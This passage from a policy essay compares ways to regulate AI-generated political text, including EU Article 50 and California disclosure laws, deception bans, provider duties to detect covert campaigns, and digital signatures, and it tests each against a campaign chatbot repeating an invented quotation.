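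All of these laws except the 2019 bot law concern consumers or companion chatbots. A campaign chatbot that only answers questions about a candidate sells nothing and might not try to befriend anyone, so it could fall outside most of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 also leaves unclear which general-purpose chatbots count as companions.

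Article 50(1) has no such limit by subject. The European Commission reads it to cover any system that can respond to people, from one that sends a single email reply to a social media bot. Simple automatic replies and translation tools fall outside it. In the Commission's reading, the exception for obvious cases applies only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI. A coding assistant for professional developers qualifies for the exception, but a help-desk chatbot open to the public does not. Providers cannot satisfy the duty with a line in the terms of use, a watermark or the name "assistant", because a person could easily miss or misread these. The system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is.

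### Assistants that speak and agents that send

Many voice assistants write an answer with a language model and then use speech software to read it aloud. Taken literally, California's AI Transparency Act requires a hidden mark in the spoken answer but no mark on the same answer shown as text. In Europe, both versions need a mark in principle. However, the European Commission accepts that live output that nobody records may go unmarked if marking is not technically feasible and listeners know, for example from a spoken notice, that it comes from AI.

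Laws about conversations handle voice assistants more easily. In a telephone call, the Commission expects a plain spoken statement at the start, with reminders if the call is interrupted or the system changes role. It does not accept a tone alone. SB 243 exempts some stand-alone smart speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A speaker that acted as a user's confidant would therefore lose the exemption.

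AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, raise a harder problem. If a user reads and sends an email that a chatbot drafted, the recipient is dealing with the user, and Article 50(1) does not apply. If the user's agent sends the same email and answers the reply, the provider must have designed the agent to identify itself. According to the Commission, this duty remains unless somebody properly reviews the message and sends it, and the mere possibility of review is not enough. Two recipients could therefore receive the same text, one with a notice and one without.

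The Commission also expects an AI agent to disclose whom it is acting for. This non-binding reading goes beyond the text of Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI system. Disclosure would help recipients hold somebody responsible for what an agent promises or alleges. But under such a rule, Margaret McIntyre would have had to give up the anonymity that the Supreme Court protected if she had sent her leaflet against the school tax through an agent.

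The duty falls on the provider, so it also covers text generated by private users, who have no labelling duty of their own under the AI Act. The provider must mark text that an agent writes for people to read, but not its web requests or its messages to other machines. Many agent messages are shorter than the EU code's 200-token threshold for a watermark, so the notice may be the recipient's only sign that a machine wrote the message.

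California's 2019 law deals less well with agents. It defines a bot as an automated account whose activity is almost entirely "not the result of a person". An account whose owner writes half the posts and leaves the rest to an agent is not a bot by that definition. Even if the account were fully automated, the owner could argue that the posts result from her instructions.

AB 410, a bill to amend the law, would have closed much of this gap. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 410* (2025), it would have defined a bot as any account or application that people could take for human and whose output came almost entirely from generative AI. A bot would have had to disclose its nature at first contact and answer truthfully if asked, whatever the subject and whatever its user intended. Public prosecutors could have sought $1,000 per violation. The Assembly passed the bill, but a committee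 held it back in August 2025, according to the California Legislature's record of *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025).

### Banning the deception or disclosing the machine

A legislature could instead ban harmful deception in any medium, as fraud and defamation law already do. Such a ban would cover a false quotation in a post, a clip or a chatbot's answer, but not truthful persuasion by a machine that is not disclosed as one. Investigators can wait for a complaint before seeking anyone's records, so the intrusion on privacy is fairly small.

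Rules against false political statements can severely restrict speech, because officials must decide which statements are false. That was the judge's main objection to California's AB 2839. Brown explains that a rule on chatbots could also affect the rights of listeners. The US government had refused a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist invited to a university colloquium, and in *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972) the Supreme Court acknowledged that the refusal limited the rights of people who wanted to hear him. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reasons from that case that restrictions on what a chatbot may tell people need justification even if the chatbot has no rights. The philosopher Marciel's work on the right to information allows for the opposite conclusion, that a democracy may have to regulate what people hear to keep them well informed.

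Liars can evade a deception ban by staying anonymous or working from abroad. Chatbots create a different gap, because these laws usually apply only if a person knew the statement was false. If a campaign orders its chatbot to repeat an invented quotation, prosecutors can examine the order. If the model makes up the quotation itself, there may be nobody who knew it was false. Brown reports a related argument by the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn that a language model cannot really assert anything, because nobody can punish it for being wrong, and losing credibility does not harm it as it would a human speaker.

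The evidence that bans work is mixed. The FCC punished Steve Kramer for the Biden robocall, but not until eight months after the calls, and a jury acquitted him of the criminal charges. A penalty may deter other consultants, though nobody has measured how many.

Requiring chatbots to tell people that they are talking to a machine addresses a narrower harm, in which someone mistakes the machine for a friend, a supporter or an official. Enforcing the requirement doesn't involve judging whether statements are true or recording what anyone said, and an inspector can test a public chatbot by talking to it. The requirement compels speech, but usually from a company to its customers, which American courts allow more readily than compelled political speech. A law requiring notices from campaign chatbots would be easier to challenge.

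Criminals running romance scams will ignore a notice rule, as they already ignore the laws against fraud. Honest operators may comply by repeating banners, which the Commission warns people stop noticing. A notice may also do little against persuasion, since the American voters in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them and still changed their views. Those experiments did not compare disclosed with undisclosed chatbots, so a notice might still reduce the effect. No one appears to have measured whether California's 2019 law reduced the number of undisclosed bots.

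### Making providers look for organised misuse

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already investigate covert campaigns run by their users and publish some of the results, but they choose what to investigate and what to disclose. A law could require every large provider to look for organised misuse, close the accounts responsible and report the cases to a regulator or to the platforms where the text appeared.

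This design suits harms that depend on volume. One false comment in a public consultation looks like any other comment, but a provider can see that a single customer requested 5,000 of them, written as if by different people. The provider can find this pattern even if every comment is too short for a watermark, and without deciding whether any of them is true.

An operator can evade the duty by running a downloadable model on his own computer, or by dividing the work among several providers so that none sees the pattern. Sharing reports between providers would make dividing the work harder, but would also spread information about innocent customers.

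The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics. Suppose a provider has 100 million users, 1,000 of whom work for covert campaigns, and its software flags 90 per cent of those 1,000 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 900 campaign workers and about 100,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would work for a covert campaign. Looking only at groups of linked accounts that make unusually many similar requests would reduce false alarms but would also miss small campaigns.

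Free speech would also suffer if people avoided discussing politics with a chatbot because they feared being reported to the government. Chomanski and Lauwaert see a risk that labels will lead officials to look harder at their critics. That risk would be greater if officials could demand conversations, though a law could reduce it by requiring them to get a court order for users' names. The reports could follow California's SB 243, which from July 2027 requires operators to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services, and bars the reports from identifying anyone.

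The published cases show that providers can find some organised misuse, but not what share they find, because nobody knows how many campaigns went unnoticed. Closing an account may also only send its owner to another company. Fábrega and colleagues recommend independent tests of tools for marking AI content. The case for testing how well providers detect misuse is stronger, since outsiders cannot inspect the conversations at all. A regulator could hire a team to run a harmless imitation campaign and record how long each provider took to notice it.

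### Signing what is genuine

Another approach leaves synthetic text unmarked and makes genuine documents easier to verify. An election office, for example, would hold a secret key and publish a matching public one. When it issued a notice about polling places, its software would compute a short code from the exact text and sign that code with the secret key. A reader's software could use the public key to check that the notice came from the office and that nobody had changed a character since.

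A signature identifies who vouches for a text, so it protects against impersonation, including forged letters from officials and invented emails from executives. It doesn't protect against someone who lies in his own name. It also doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because an author can sign a chatbot's essay as easily as her own. The EU's exemption for reviewed text similarly depends on who accepts responsibility for it.

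A forger can publish unsigned text instead of breaking a signature, so signing works only where readers expect a signature and notice when it is missing. That is realistic for court orders, bank instructions and election notices, which come from a limited number of institutions, but not for neighbours' posts. Copying is also a problem, because someone who pastes one paragraph of a signed notice into a chat has changed the signed text and usually leaves the signature behind.

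Public bodies lose almost no privacy by signing their text, but individuals could lose a lot. If platforms favoured signed posts by verified people, writers who needed anonymity would lose readers even if no law restricted them. Some systems can prove that a poster is a real person without revealing which one, but someone must still check the poster's identity at the start.

The Commission suggests using signatures in the EU's digital identity wallets, which can store signed statements about an agent's identity and what its owner has authorised it to do. A hospital receiving a message from a patient's agent could then check that the patient had authorised the agent, which an "I am an AI" notice cannot prove.

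Email gives some evidence of how well signing works at scale. Many mail systems sign messages on behalf of the sending domain, the part of the address after the @ sign, and receiving systems check the signature automatically. This makes it harder to forge an exact address, but it does not stop a criminal who registers a similar domain or takes over a real account. American businesses still lose a lot of money to business email compromise. The losses might have been greater without signatures, but the FBI's figures cannot show that.

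### The hospital lie told by a chatbot

Suppose the rival's consultancy puts a chatbot on the campaign website and includes the invented quotation in its standing instructions. Three days before the vote, a resident asks the chatbot about the county hospital, and it answers that the candidate told her donors, "The hospital closes in my first year."

A ban on deception would cover the consultancy, which knew the quotation was false and told the chatbot to repeat it. The instructions would be better evidence than prosecutors usually have, because they record the lie in the consultancy's own words.

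The resident would learn from a notice that she was talking to a machine, which she may already have assumed on a campaign website, but not that the quotation was invented. The notice would even protect the consultancy under California's 2019 law, which does not hold people liable for a bot's statements if they disclose the bot.

The provider whose model runs the chatbot could read the instructions, but one customer with one false quotation does not look like an organised campaign. The provider's software would be more likely to flag the consultancy if it set up 200 such chatbots under the names of invented residents' groups. Signatures would not help much either, because the candidate could sign a denial and the county could sign a statement that it had no plan to close the hospital, but neither would prove what she said at dinner.

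The outcome changes if the resident asks a general-purpose chatbot, which searches the web, finds the anonymous post and repeats it as fact. The person who wrote the post lied, but neither the provider nor the resident knew the quotation was false. A notice that the answer comes from AI adds nothing, because the resident chose to use a chatbot. Signed documents become more useful, since a provider could design its chatbot to look for official statements and flag quotations whose only source is an anonymous post.

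The provider can also correct the answer for everyone who asks, within hours of a complaint. A court would struggle to act that fast, and deleting the original post does not change what the chatbot has already picked up from copies. But two or three days before an election, the provider would have to decide whether to believe the candidate's denial or the supposed guest. If the guest had been real and the quotation accurate, the correction would keep a true report from voters.
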